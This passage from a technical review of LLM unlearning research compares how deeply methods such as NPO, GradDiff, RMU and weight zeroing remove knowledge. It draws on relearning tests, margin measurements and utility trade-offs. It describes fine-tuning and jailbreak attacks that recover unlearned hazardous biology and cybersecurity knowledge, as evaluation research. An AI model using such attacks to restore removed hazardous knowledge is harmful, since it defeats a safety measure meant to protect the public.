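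Passing a 4-bit test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, while failing one is much stronger evidence that it was only suppressed, provided that the retrained model does not give the same answers when it is also rounded to 4 bits. A company that plans to release a 4-bit model should still measure forgetting on that version, but it needs a relearning test to tell whether the knowledge is gone.

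## The case that the loss sets the depth and more time does not

Yin and colleagues argue that early stopping is not the reason unlearning stays shallow, because longer training does not make it deeper. In their account, an unlearning run settles where the forget loss and the retain term balance, and at that point the forgotten answers are still easy to recover. More epochs of the same training leave the model where it is, so the remedy is a different loss. They support this with measurements of 14 methods and a theorem that depends on one main assumption.

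### The margin cliff

The answer margin, the correct token's log-probability minus its strongest rival's, is negative when the model prefers a wrong token. Most tokens in an answer are routine wording that any fluent model predicts, so an average over all of them would say little about forgetting. Yin and colleagues therefore use one token per answer, the one where the model's prediction is most uncertain, and average over the forget set. The *cliff gap* compares this average with the retrained model's:

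cliff gap = model's average margin on the forget set − retrained model's average margin on the forget set.

On the 10% TOFU task, the retrained 1-billion-parameter model has an average margin of −4.01, which means the correct token is typically about 1/55 as likely as the strongest alternative. After NPO the margin is −2.03, or about 1/8. The correct token is typically no longer the most likely one, but the NPO model still gives it a much higher relative probability than a model never trained on the answer does. The cliff gap, which is the difference between the two margins, is 1.98.

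Yin and colleagues measured the gap for 14 methods at three Llama-3 sizes and found it positive in 41 of 42 cases. They call this pattern the *margin cliff*. The table gives the average margins for five of the methods.

| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
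| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | 0.28 |

The one exception is GradDiff at 8B, which had lost its general abilities, with ROUGE scores of 0.09 or less on real authors and world facts. But losing utility does not guarantee a negative gap, since the 1B model unlearned with PDU, another gradient-based method, had a model utility of zero and a gap of 2.89.

All 14 margins at 1B are between −2.33 and −0.14, which fits Yin and colleagues' description of a narrow band, but the 8B margins range from −5.42 to 2.49. The methods nearly always end on the same side of the retrained model, though at different levels.

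The pattern is also much weaker outside TOFU. On MUSE's News task, 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin, and relearning raised the average ROUGE score only from 0.047 to 0.053. This fits the idea that a small gap means little recovery, but it also means the cliff is not a general feature of unlearning.

### Does the gap predict recovery?

Yin and colleagues ran their relearning test on 20 forget-set examples with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and scored the answers to the remaining questions with ROUGE. The Spearman rank correlation between the cliff gap and this score was 0.91 at 1B, 0.89 at 3B and 0.78 at 8B, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order.

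These figures combine the original unlearned models with versions given Margin Calibration, the further training that Yin and colleagues propose. That training is designed to lower the margin and also lowers recovery, so the two groups are far apart on both measures. Within the original models alone, the published scores give correlations of about 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66.

Even those correlations may be too high, because NPO and four of its variants have almost identical margins and recovery scores at every size. Counting these five as one method reduces the correlations to roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which are very uncertain figures because only nine or ten methods remain. The gap clearly separates models with Margin Calibration from those without it, but it predicts less reliably which standard methods will resist relearning.

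The recovery scores also need a baseline. After relearning, the 14 original 1B models scored between 0.34 and 0.58. Di Gennaro and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.40 on the same TOFU task without any relearning. A score of 0.35 may therefore reflect the style of the answers more than recovered facts, but 0.58 is harder to explain that way.

### Why training might settle too early

A forget loss is *saturating* if its gradient on a token shrinks toward zero as the token's probability approaches zero. Once a token is unlikely, such a loss barely lowers its probability further.

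As the gradient from the forget loss fades, the retain term still affects the weights. The forget and retain sets share much of their wording. On the 10% TOFU task, about 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also appear in the retain set. A weight change that makes a forgotten answer less likely can therefore make retained answers less likely too, and the retain term opposes such changes. Training settles where the gradients from the two terms cancel.

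An example with invented numbers shows the difference the loss makes. Let p be the probability of a forgotten token, with log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that in each step the forget loss lowers the log-odds by p, while the retain term raises them by 0.02. The probability falls to 0.02 and stays there. Under GA, the forget loss would lower the log-odds by 1 − p instead. At p = 0.02 that is 0.98, far more than the retain term's 0.02, so the probability would keep falling. GA with a retain term can settle only if the retain term's effect grows as the damage does.

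### The theorem and its assumption

Yin and colleagues' theorem applies to a *stationary point*, where the gradients of the forget loss and the weighted retain loss cancel out (more exactly, to a local minimum of their sum). It has two steps:

1. The strongest rival can't have a probability above 1 − p, so a token's margin is at least its log-odds. If the correct token has a probability of 5% and its strongest rival 30%, the margin is −1.8 and the log-odds are −2.9.
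2. The key assumption is that, at every such minimum, the average log-odds of the chosen tokens stay above some floor. The margin must then be above the floor too.

Together these give

cliff gap ≥ floor − retrained model's average margin.

The gap must be positive if the floor is higher than the retrained model's margin. This step is mathematically correct, so the argument depends on whether such a floor exists and how high it is. Yin and colleagues assume that the floor never falls as the retain weight or the overlap in wording increases, and that it disappears if there is no overlap. They report the overlap for only one TOFU task, so the predicted effect of overlap remains untested.

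The argument for the floor relies on saturation and covers ten of the 14 methods: NPO, its seven variants, SimNPO and JensUn. JensUn trains the model toward a target that gives the correct token almost no probability, and its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to p. Saturation makes a floor plausible for these ten methods, but the proof does not derive one.

The argument is weak for NPO at the usual b = 0.1, because one unlikely token still leaves more than half of the push in place. Yin and colleagues show that this push is at most 2(p/p₀)^b, where p₀ is the token's probability under the target model. For a token that started with a probability near 1, this limit guarantees a push below 0.1 only once the probability has fallen to about 10^−13. At 1B, the average probability of the correct token at the measured positions was far higher, between 0.8% and 15% depending on the method.

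For the other four methods, Yin and colleagues assume the floor directly. The push from GradDiff, RMU and PDU does not fade. UNDIAL trains the model toward a flattened copy of its original predictions, so its gradient disappears once the correct token's probability reaches the level set by that copy, which is above zero.

If saturation kept unlearning shallow, these four methods should unlearn more deeply than the other ten. The table averages the published results for each group. The 8B averages leave out RSNPO, an NPO variant that was not tested for relearning at that size.

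| Model size | Saturating: margin | Saturating: ROUGE after relearning | Others: margin | Others: ROUGE after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.28 | 0.41 | −1.20 | 0.43 |
| 3B | −0.81 | 0.43 | −0.89 | 0.42 |
| 8B | −0.84 | 0.38 | −2.17 | 0.40 |

The two groups are almost the same at 1B and 3B. At 8B the other methods have a lower average margin, mostly because of GradDiff and RMU, but they are no harder to reverse. Saturation therefore can't be the main reason some methods are shallow, although the retain term could still limit the depth of both groups.

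### What the log-odds measurements add

A token's margin is at least its log-odds, so a model whose average log-odds exceed the retrained model's margin must have a positive gap, even without assuming a floor. Yin and colleagues found that 34 of the 42 cases meet this condition (nine at 1B, 13 at 3B and 12 at 8B). NPO at 1B does not meet it, because its log-odds average −4.30, below the retrained model's margin of −4.01, even though its own margin is well above −4.01.

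This check is less informative than it may seem, because the same pass through the model also gives the margin, which already shows a positive gap in 41 cases. More importantly, the log-odds of a finished model show where its training ended, but they can't show a floor, which would mean that further training would not have lowered them.

### Is longer training really no substitute?

Yin and colleagues write that "longer training is not a substitute" because further epochs of the same objective leave its stationary points unchanged. This is true of a model that has reached a stationary point, but it does not show whether ordinary unlearning runs reach one.

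Typical runs are short. Zhang and colleagues run NPO for ten epochs in batches of 32, which is only about 125 updates on the 10% TOFU task. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* also uses ten epochs for most of its methods, but in batches of 16, which gives about 250 updates. It stops GA after 1 to 2.5 epochs to avoid collapse. Dorna and colleagues choose among runs by memorization and utility alone, so the chosen run need not have converged.

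A flat training curve does not show that training has reached a balance point either. The falling learning rate in Zhang and colleagues' runs would have slowed changes to the weights even if the gradient was still large. The approach to a balance point can also be slow in itself. In the invented example, a token's probability starts at 10% and falls to 2.9% after 50 steps and 2.3% after 100, still above its final 2%. With a weaker retain term, the final probability would be lower and take longer to reach.

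Yin and colleagues describe their 14 models as converged, but they don't report the size of the remaining gradients or any longer runs of the original methods. The runs of 20 and 40 steps described earlier don't test convergence either, because they were shortened versions of Margin Calibration, which normally takes 80 steps.

Another appendix comes closer to testing the effect of extra training time. In one variant of Margin Calibration, the added forget loss is largely inactive, so most of the pressure to forget comes from the original method's own loss. Recovery after relearning still fell for all 14 methods, with a further loss of utility. This suggests that the original losses had not reached their limit, but the variant also changed how training protected the retain set, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of extra time.

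### The NPO theorem and the role of the retain term

Zhang and colleagues' theorem, in which the weights drift without limit even under NPO, does not contradict Yin and colleagues' floor, because the floor requires a retain term and the theorem has none. Both teams would expect the margin to keep falling without a retain term.

Even slow drift can matter. In the simplified model behind that theorem, doubling an already long NPO run shifts the logit of a forgotten example by a further (log 2)/b, or about 6.9 when b = 0.1. That is larger than the cliff gaps at 1B, which are between 1.7 and 3.9, but the comparison is loose because a language model spreads the shift over all the tokens of an answer.

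When Zhang and colleagues included a retain term in their synthetic experiment, NPO's distance from the retrained model on retained data stabilized within the 2,000 steps, while GA's kept growing. This is some evidence of a balance point for NPO but not for GradDiff, where Yin and colleagues have to assume the floor. However, the experiment trained only 128 weights, and a large language model has much more capacity to satisfy both losses. If it can learn to treat forgotten and retained questions differently, it can keep lowering the probability of forgotten answers without making retained ones less likely, so the two losses need not balance at any particular level.

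### Explanations based on where the weights change

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) attribute weak unlearning to which weights the edit changes. They call a large weight forget-critical if its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set, and retain-critical if the reverse is true. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates its input, so fine-tuning on retained data alone can't easily undo changes to forget-critical weights. Their score, FRAG, measures how closely the squared weight changes align with forget-critical weights, minus how closely they align with retain-critical ones.

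They tested FRAG on 30 unlearned models with reasonable utility, fine-tuning each on a mixture of forget and retain data. Its rank correlation with the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, so higher scores went with less recovery. The correlation for the total distance the weights had moved was only −0.36. Without the six models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. However, FRAG mainly distinguishes methods that edit selected weights from ordinary training, and is much less useful for ranking methods such as GradDiff and NPO against each other.

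Chen and colleagues propose a selective method that sets forget-critical weights to zero while avoiding retain-critical ones, and it uses no forget loss. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over the three TOFU tasks. Utility is the score before relearning, and lower extraction strength means less recovery.

| Model | Utility | Extraction strength after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.60 | 0.07 |
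| GradDiff | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Zeroing selected weights | 0.49 | 0.20 |

At nearly the same utility, zeroing selected weights left less to recover than training with either GradDiff or NPO. GradDiff, whose push never fades, was easier to reverse than NPO. On the 3B model, zeroing weights again left less to recover than NPO (0.20 compared with 0.28), but utility was also lower (0.56 compared with 0.66).

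*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives much the same explanation as Sondej and colleagues did for RepSelect: relearning easily reverses changes along the directions in which the model's internal representations vary most, while changes along the minor directions resist it better. On both accounts, a better loss helps only if it also moves the edit to other directions.

### What this would mean for early stopping

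If Yin and colleagues are right, the choice of checkpoint matters less than the form of the loss. Stopping early could leave a model further above the floor than necessary, but no later checkpoint from the same run would get below it. An experimenter who wanted deeper forgetting would do better to use relearning tests to compare different losses than to compare the eighth epoch with the tenth.

Utility limits would still matter, because the floor can rise with the retain weight. An experimenter who uses a heavy retain term to protect utility may end up with a higher floor, even if training runs to convergence. The selection argument would then apply more to the choice of settings than to the stopping time.

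A direct test would be to train with the same objective several times longer at a constant learning rate and record the cliff gap, the size of the combined gradient and recovery after relearning. If the gap leveled off above zero as the gradient approached zero, more training time would not substitute for a different loss. If the gap and recovery kept falling while utility held steady, early stopping would partly explain why unlearning is shallow.

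## Whether loosening the utility limit removes more knowledge

If unlearning is shallow because of the utility limit, loosening the limit should leave less knowledge to recover. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran the most direct test of this prediction. They unlearned facts with increasing strength, accepting more damage to the model, and then tried to recover them. Facts from the model's original training mostly returned, even when the damage was severe.

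### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. If unlearning has removed the year of the World Health Organization's founding (1948), the weights should give no clue to it. Apart from random variation in training, they should look the same as if the true year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. This is impractical to compute for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning test:

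1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could guess from one another.
2. Split them into a set T of 628 facts and a set V of 157.
3. Unlearn both sets.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

T contains almost no information about the facts in V, so if training on T restores accuracy on V, those facts must still have been in the weights. If accuracy doesn't recover, the facts may still be there, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, where training on T would not reach it.

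Three of the four datasets contain facts that the model learned in pretraining. Years covers major events of the 20th century. WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions after aggressive filtering for overlap. The third groups MMLU subjects so that T and V come from different fields. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, so Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model these pairings by fine-tuning.

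They unlearned these facts from Llama-3-8B with GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong answer option. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not succeed by suppressing one format. For retraining, they tried six learning rates and kept the best accuracy over six epochs, averaged over two choices of V.

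### Results with a 5% limit

Deeb and Roger report a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining.

The original model is also retrained on T to correct for anything models learn from it about the question format. When retain accuracy could fall by at most 5% of its original value, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three pretrained datasets.

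The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge remains because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. A model that knew nothing would still get 25% of four-option questions right, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still remain.

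### Results with looser limits

To test whether the retain loss was limiting the unlearning methods, Deeb and Roger varied RMU's retain coefficient on Years from 1,000 to 0. A smaller coefficient gives stronger unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell well before retain accuracy, so a moderate setting already looked successful. At the strongest settings, retain accuracy dropped to 25%, yet accuracy on V after retraining remained high.

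Deeb and Roger also repeated the comparison of all three methods with limits of 10%, 30% and 100% (no limit). Even without a retain loss, retraining often restored the forgotten facts. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the paper, Roger adds that no method came close to halving accuracy on V after retraining, even at strengths that began to destroy the model. Deeb and Roger conclude that the need to preserve retained knowledge was not what restricted these methods.

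These experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of the selection argument. In the earlier illustration, dropping the retain term raised the share of knowledge removed from zero to half. But in these experiments, the damaging runs that an experimenter would normally reject were mostly shallow too, so rejecting them excluded few deep ones.

The results do not rule out a smaller effect. The 88% figure applies only to the 5% limit, and "often" implies exceptions. If the original accuracy is 70%, half is 35%, only 10 points above guessing, so a method could remove a good deal of knowledge without halving accuracy. Deeb and Roger write that the methods removed little "especially when these methods maintain good retain accuracy", which suggests that the stronger settings removed somewhat more.

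RMU may also be a poor test of what a looser limit allows. Its forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on the text to be forgotten and a fixed random vector. The loss reaches its minimum once the activations match that vector, even if the facts are still stored elsewhere. Without a retain loss, RMU can also scramble activations on ordinary text, which ruins the model without removing those facts. GradDiff without a retain loss is a better test because it becomes plain GA, whose loss has no minimum.

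### Strength and length of training

Deeb and Roger varied the strength of unlearning through the retain coefficient. They don't report varying the number of steps, and they give a run length, 11 epochs, only for a separate experiment. That experiment used Lion, an optimizer that moves each weight by about the same amount at every step, regardless of gradient size. If the main runs also used Lion, lowering the coefficient changed the direction of the edit but not how far each weight could move. Varying the coefficient therefore gives good evidence about retain losses and utility limits, but not about much longer training.

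A higher learning rate moves the weights further. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier, raising the rate sixfold almost eliminated recovery, but the model also lost nearly all of its retained knowledge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn, reports that a higher learning rate or a heavier forget loss lowers accuracy on forgotten facts but often breaks the model.

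*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested whether earlier turns in a conversation can bring back forgotten answers. Higher learning rates reduced this recovery, but they also made the models less sensitive to the conversation in general. The researchers attribute the reduced recovery to this lower sensitivity rather than to deeper removal. They did not retrain the models, so their experiment can't show whether the knowledge was still there.

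### Facts learned in fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. An original model that knows the birthdays should score close to 100%, so a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, it scored at most 31.2% on V. By this test, GradDiff and training on wrong answers had removed nearly all knowledge of the birthdays.

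A stress test by Deeb and Roger suggests that retraining on some birthdays can revive others. They taught the birthdays to a model by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them with GradDiff by changing only the second half, so the facts must have remained in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%.

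An early version of the paper reported high recovery on Random Birthdays as well. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, the result reversed for GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The results for pretrained facts did not change.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. A commenter on Roger's post proposed instead that the model memorizes random birthdays in isolation, which makes each one easier to erase and prevents retraining on some from reviving others. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events are also fairly isolated facts, so if the commenter were right, results for the Years dataset should have fallen between those for Random Birthdays and the other datasets, but Years behaved like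 the other pretrained datasets.

Repetition in the training data may be part of the explanation. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some ten times as often as others. They then unlearned question-and-answer pairs about the people's employers. In a 20-million-parameter model, accuracy on these questions fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies. But when prompted with the beginning of a biography, the model still completed the frequent ones about 20 points more accurately than the rare ones. Larger models also lost the answers but kept even more of the biographies. The researchers found a similar effect of frequency for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public.

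The model learned all the biographies in the same stage of training, so frequency matters even without a difference between pretraining and fine-tuning. A fact found throughout the pretraining data may therefore be harder to remove than one learned in a short fine-tuning run. Experiments on TOFU, a dataset about authors who are also invented, may overstate how well the same methods would remove real knowledge. It is unclear by how much, since Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset.

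### Damage without removal in later experiments

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied Deeb and Roger's test to other methods on smaller sets of hazardous questions. The researchers stopped each run at a chosen rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text. They allowed some methods a larger rise so that every method brought accuracy on the forgotten facts close to guessing. The table shows the rise in loss and the accuracy on V after retraining, both in percent. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology.

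| Method | Cybersecurity: rise in loss | Cybersecurity: accuracy | Biology: rise in loss | Biology: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 50 | 57.0 | 53 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 58 | 57.1 | 42 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 21 | 54.6 | 30 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 13 | 55.8 | 36 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 0.1 | 37.2 | 0.1 | 29.7 |

GA and NPO did the most damage to general text prediction, and the forgotten knowledge returned in full. Recovery was also extensive after MLP Breaking, which trains feed-forward layers to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. Adding CIR, Sondej and Yang's technique for keeping updates out of directions that many topics share, greatly reduced both the damage and the recovery. V has only about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, but these differences are large.

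The researchers say that the limit on the loss mainly controls the number of training steps. GA and NPO were therefore shallow even in runs long enough to raise the loss by about half. However, the table compares different methods, and a method that damages the model quickly may reach a loose limit in few steps.

In a more extreme example from Chen and colleagues, on TOFU's 10% task, GA reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's utility to zero and its extraction strength on the forget set to 0.03. One epoch of fine-tuning on the retain set alone restored utility to 0.60 and raised extraction strength to 0.39. The retrained model scored only 0.06 after the same fine-tuning, so the GA model must still have held much of the knowledge that came back. When the fine-tuning data also included the forget set, extraction strength rose to 0.49, compared with 0.07 for the retrained model.

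The results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions can't show whether the hazardous knowledge survived. Zephyr-7B models that GA or NPO had ruined still scored about 25% after fine-tuning on retained data, but their MMLU scores also stayed near 25%, so the fine-tuning had not restored the models' general ability.

A Qwen2.5-14B model unlearned with GradDiff is a better counterexample. Its MMLU score fell only from 79% to 73%, while its cybersecurity accuracy fell from 58% to 25% and recovered only to 28% after an attack. Chen and colleagues nevertheless excluded the model from their ranking as degenerate. The attack used only retained data, which on TOFU usually recovers less than an attack that includes the forget set.

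Tests that use prompts instead of retraining also show that lost utility is a poor guide to how durable unlearning is. Diamant and colleagues found that NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 59% to 42%, while RMU lowered it only to 58%. Yet the best jailbreak raised accuracy on hazardous biology to 52% for NPO and only 36% for RMU. Deeb and Roger, however, recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the same publicly released RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so its resistance to prompts does not mean that RMU removed the knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) likewise found RMU highly vulnerable to recovery, although RMU preserved 99.2% of utility. No method in that benchmark combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and high utility.

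### When a looser limit does help

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of individual methods, which comes closer to testing the utility limit itself. They compared RMU with their own weight-zeroing method at similar levels of utility. The table shows how much extraction strength rose on the 5% TOFU task after fine-tuning on both the forget and retain sets.

| Utility before the attack | RMU | Zeroing selected weights |
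|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.279 | 0.086 |
| 0.45 | 0.263 | 0.056 |
| 0.38 | 0.257 | 0.053 |

Lowering the accepted utility from 0.52 to 0.38 reduced recovery by 8% for RMU and by 38% for zeroing weights. Most of the improvement for zeroing came from the first step down in utility. On the 10% task, lowering utility from 0.52 to 0.45 reduced recovery by 25% for RMU and by about half for zeroing, so RMU is sometimes sensitive to the limit. The choice of method still mattered more than the limit, since zeroing weights at a utility of 0.52 left less to recover than RMU did at any lower utility tested.

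A separate sweep varied the share of feed-forward weights set to zero on the 10% task. Here the attack used only retained data.

| Weights zeroed | Utility before | Utility after | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 3% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
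| 10% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Retrained model | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With this method, a strict utility limit excludes the edits that best resist recovery, as expected from the selection argument. An experimenter who required a utility of 0.5 could zero only about 1% of the weights, which leaves an extraction strength of 0.15 after the attack. Zeroing 10% lowers extraction strength to the retrained model's level, but utility is still only 0.26 after fine-tuning, so part of the apparent forgetting may be a general inability to answer.

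## Whether suppression turns into removal later in training

An edit that only suppresses knowledge in its first few epochs might still remove it in later ones. If so, early stopping would end the run before the knowledge is removed. Yin and colleagues predict that later epochs won't remove it, because training longer on the same objective leaves the balance point unchanged. The obvious experiment is to save checkpoints throughout one long run and apply the same relearning test to each. Such experiments are rare, so most of the evidence comes from studies that change the size of the edit in some other way or track only outputs.

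### Growing the edit along a straight line

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, report a pattern they call "first suppress, then unlearn". Mode connectivity is the study of whether a path of intermediate weights joins two trained networks without a sudden rise in loss. For this result, they used a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Each point on the line is a mixture of the two models' weights, with t as the unlearned model's share. Wang and colleagues used the same mixtures to bring methods to equal retention.

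Cheng and Amiri evaluated 16 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1. Their language model experiments covered GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The TOFU models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Along much of the line, the mixed model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only near particular values of t. ROUGE overlap with the forgotten answers improved earlier and more smoothly than forget quality did. On MUSE, verbatim memorization fell before knowledge memorization. The paper plots these changes as curves but doesn't state the values of t at which they occurred.

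This line shows how the outputs respond as a finished edit is scaled from nothing to full size, not how the model changes over training time. A real run follows a curved path and may block and remove at different stages, whereas mixing scales both by the same factor. In the earlier illustration, one run removed 1.8 units of strength and added 4.2 units of block, so the halfway mixture would have 0.9 and 2.1, the same ratio. The line therefore can't show blocking giving way to removal.

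The late rise in forget quality may also come from the metric, a p-value, which can make a steady change look sudden. On the 10% TOFU task, which has 400 questions, a model passes only if the largest gap between the two distributions of truth ratios is below about 0.1. If the gap shrank steadily from 0.5 to 0 along the line, the p-value would still be about 3 × 10^−11 at the halfway point and wouldn't reach 0.05 until about 80% of the way along.

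The MUSE result doesn't have this problem, but uniform weakening could explain it too. A model that picks the right token 90% of the time reproduces a 50-token passage exactly in 0.5% of attempts and a three-token answer in 73%. ROUGE gives partial credit, so the measured gap is smaller, but recitation should still fail before short answers do.

All these scores measure outputs. Cheng and Amiri ran a relearning attack only on averages of several models along a path between unlearned ones. These averages withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than ordinary NPO models did. Because this comparison tests the effect of averaging, it doesn't show whether suppression turns into removal later in training.

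### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues trained Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They varied the learning rate and the number of successive unlearning requests, then briefly fine-tuned the model to see whether it relearned the material. The random-label result described earlier comes from this experiment, which also covered GA, GradDiff, GA with KL, NPO and NPO with KL. They call forgetting *catastrophic* if accuracy on the retain set collapses too, and *reversible* if brief fine-tuning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set.

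After a single unlearning request at learning rates from 3 × 10^−6 to 6 × 10^−6, fine-tuning restored forget-set accuracy to within four points of the original 78.9% for every method. After 100 requests at 5 × 10^−6, GA scored only 9.1% on the forget set and 6.2% on the retain set, yet relearning raised these scores to 80.0% and 65.0%.

Relearning failed outright only after 100 requests at 3 × 10^−5. The table shows accuracy in percent at that setting.

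| Method | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – |
| GA | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GradDiff | 9.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| GA with KL | 9.0 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| NPO | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| NPO with KL | 64.3 | 60.7 | 55.9 | 54.2 |

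The three versions of GA, like random labels, lost the retain set as well as the forget set. NPO kept more of both, but after relearning it was still 22 points short on the forget set and 20 points short on the retain set, so little of that lasting loss was specific to the forget set.

The number of requests is the closest measure here of training length. At the same high rate, GA after six requests scored 36.3% on the forget set and recovered to 70.5%, compared with 2.1% after 100 requests. Longer training therefore made the loss permanent, but the extra requests also added new material to forget, and the model also lost the knowledge it was meant to retain.

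Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on the forget set itself, so a high score afterwards may partly reflect fresh learning. After 100 requests at 5 × 10^−6, NPO with KL ended at 83.8%, above the original model. A failure to recover is harder to interpret as clean removal, because a model retrained without the forget set should be able to learn from it. A model that stays near 2% has probably lost the ability to learn or to predict text at all. At the high learning rate, the relearning run may even do harm. After six requests, it lowered GradDiff's forget-set accuracy from 77.0% to 61.6%.

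The researchers compared the models' activations layer by layer. They measured the cosine between the main direction of variation before and after unlearning, and how far the activations had shifted in the plane of the original model's two main directions. They also used centered kernel alignment, which scores the similarity of two sets of activations from 0 to 1, and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight. After one request, all four measures had barely changed.

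Averaging the shift over all layers gives a single distance. The table shows it for GA after 100 requests.

| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: relearned | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^−6 | 9.6 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10^−6 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 × 10^−5 | 133.2 | 104.6 | 121.5 | 95.3 |

The distance that activations moved separates the reversible models from the irreversible one before any relearning, while low accuracy alone does not. But at the high rate, activations on retained text moved about 90% as far as those on forgotten text, so a large distance in this experiment is a sign of general damage.

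Xu and colleagues also found one candidate for lasting forgetting that spared the rest of the model. They combined GradDiff with WAGLE, which updates only the weights that matter most for forgetting. After 50 requests, accuracy was 37.8% on the forget set and 55.9% on the retain set. Fine-tuning on retained data raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%. In a second run with a higher learning rate, fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%.

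They call this "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is needed because neither attack used any forgotten text. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The activations also hadn't moved unusually far. The first WAGLE model's distance on the forget set was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 for the GA model that recovered completely. The weaker attack may explain much of the difference in recovery.

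*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same difficulty in telling removal from damage, in relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy on hazardous questions, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30, while models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. A low recovery score can therefore be evidence of removal only if a check shows that the model still works.

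### Whether forgetting spreads to a paraphrase

Depth can also mean how many wordings of an answer the model loses. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this across the epochs of a run in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They trained six copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 40 unsafe requests, each paired with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied. Each copy learned the three kinds of response in a different order. The researchers then used GA to unlearn one of the compliant wordings and tracked the probabilities of all three responses.

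The copies began to diverge after epoch 5 and were clearly different by epoch 10. In four of them, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the other two, the paraphrase also became less likely, and both compliant answers ended up less likely than the refusal. The same loss and number of epochs therefore produced either shallow or deep forgetting, as Yu and colleagues define them, depending on what the model had learned before and in what order.

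This experiment varies actual training time, and in two of the six copies the later epochs lowered the probability of the paraphrase when the earlier ones had not. But this may only mean that suppression now covers more wordings, and the experiment has no relearning test to distinguish that from removal. GA without a retain term also lowers the probability of much unrelated text. In the two deep cases, however, the refusal stayed more likely than either compliant answer, which suggests that the effect wasn't just general damage.

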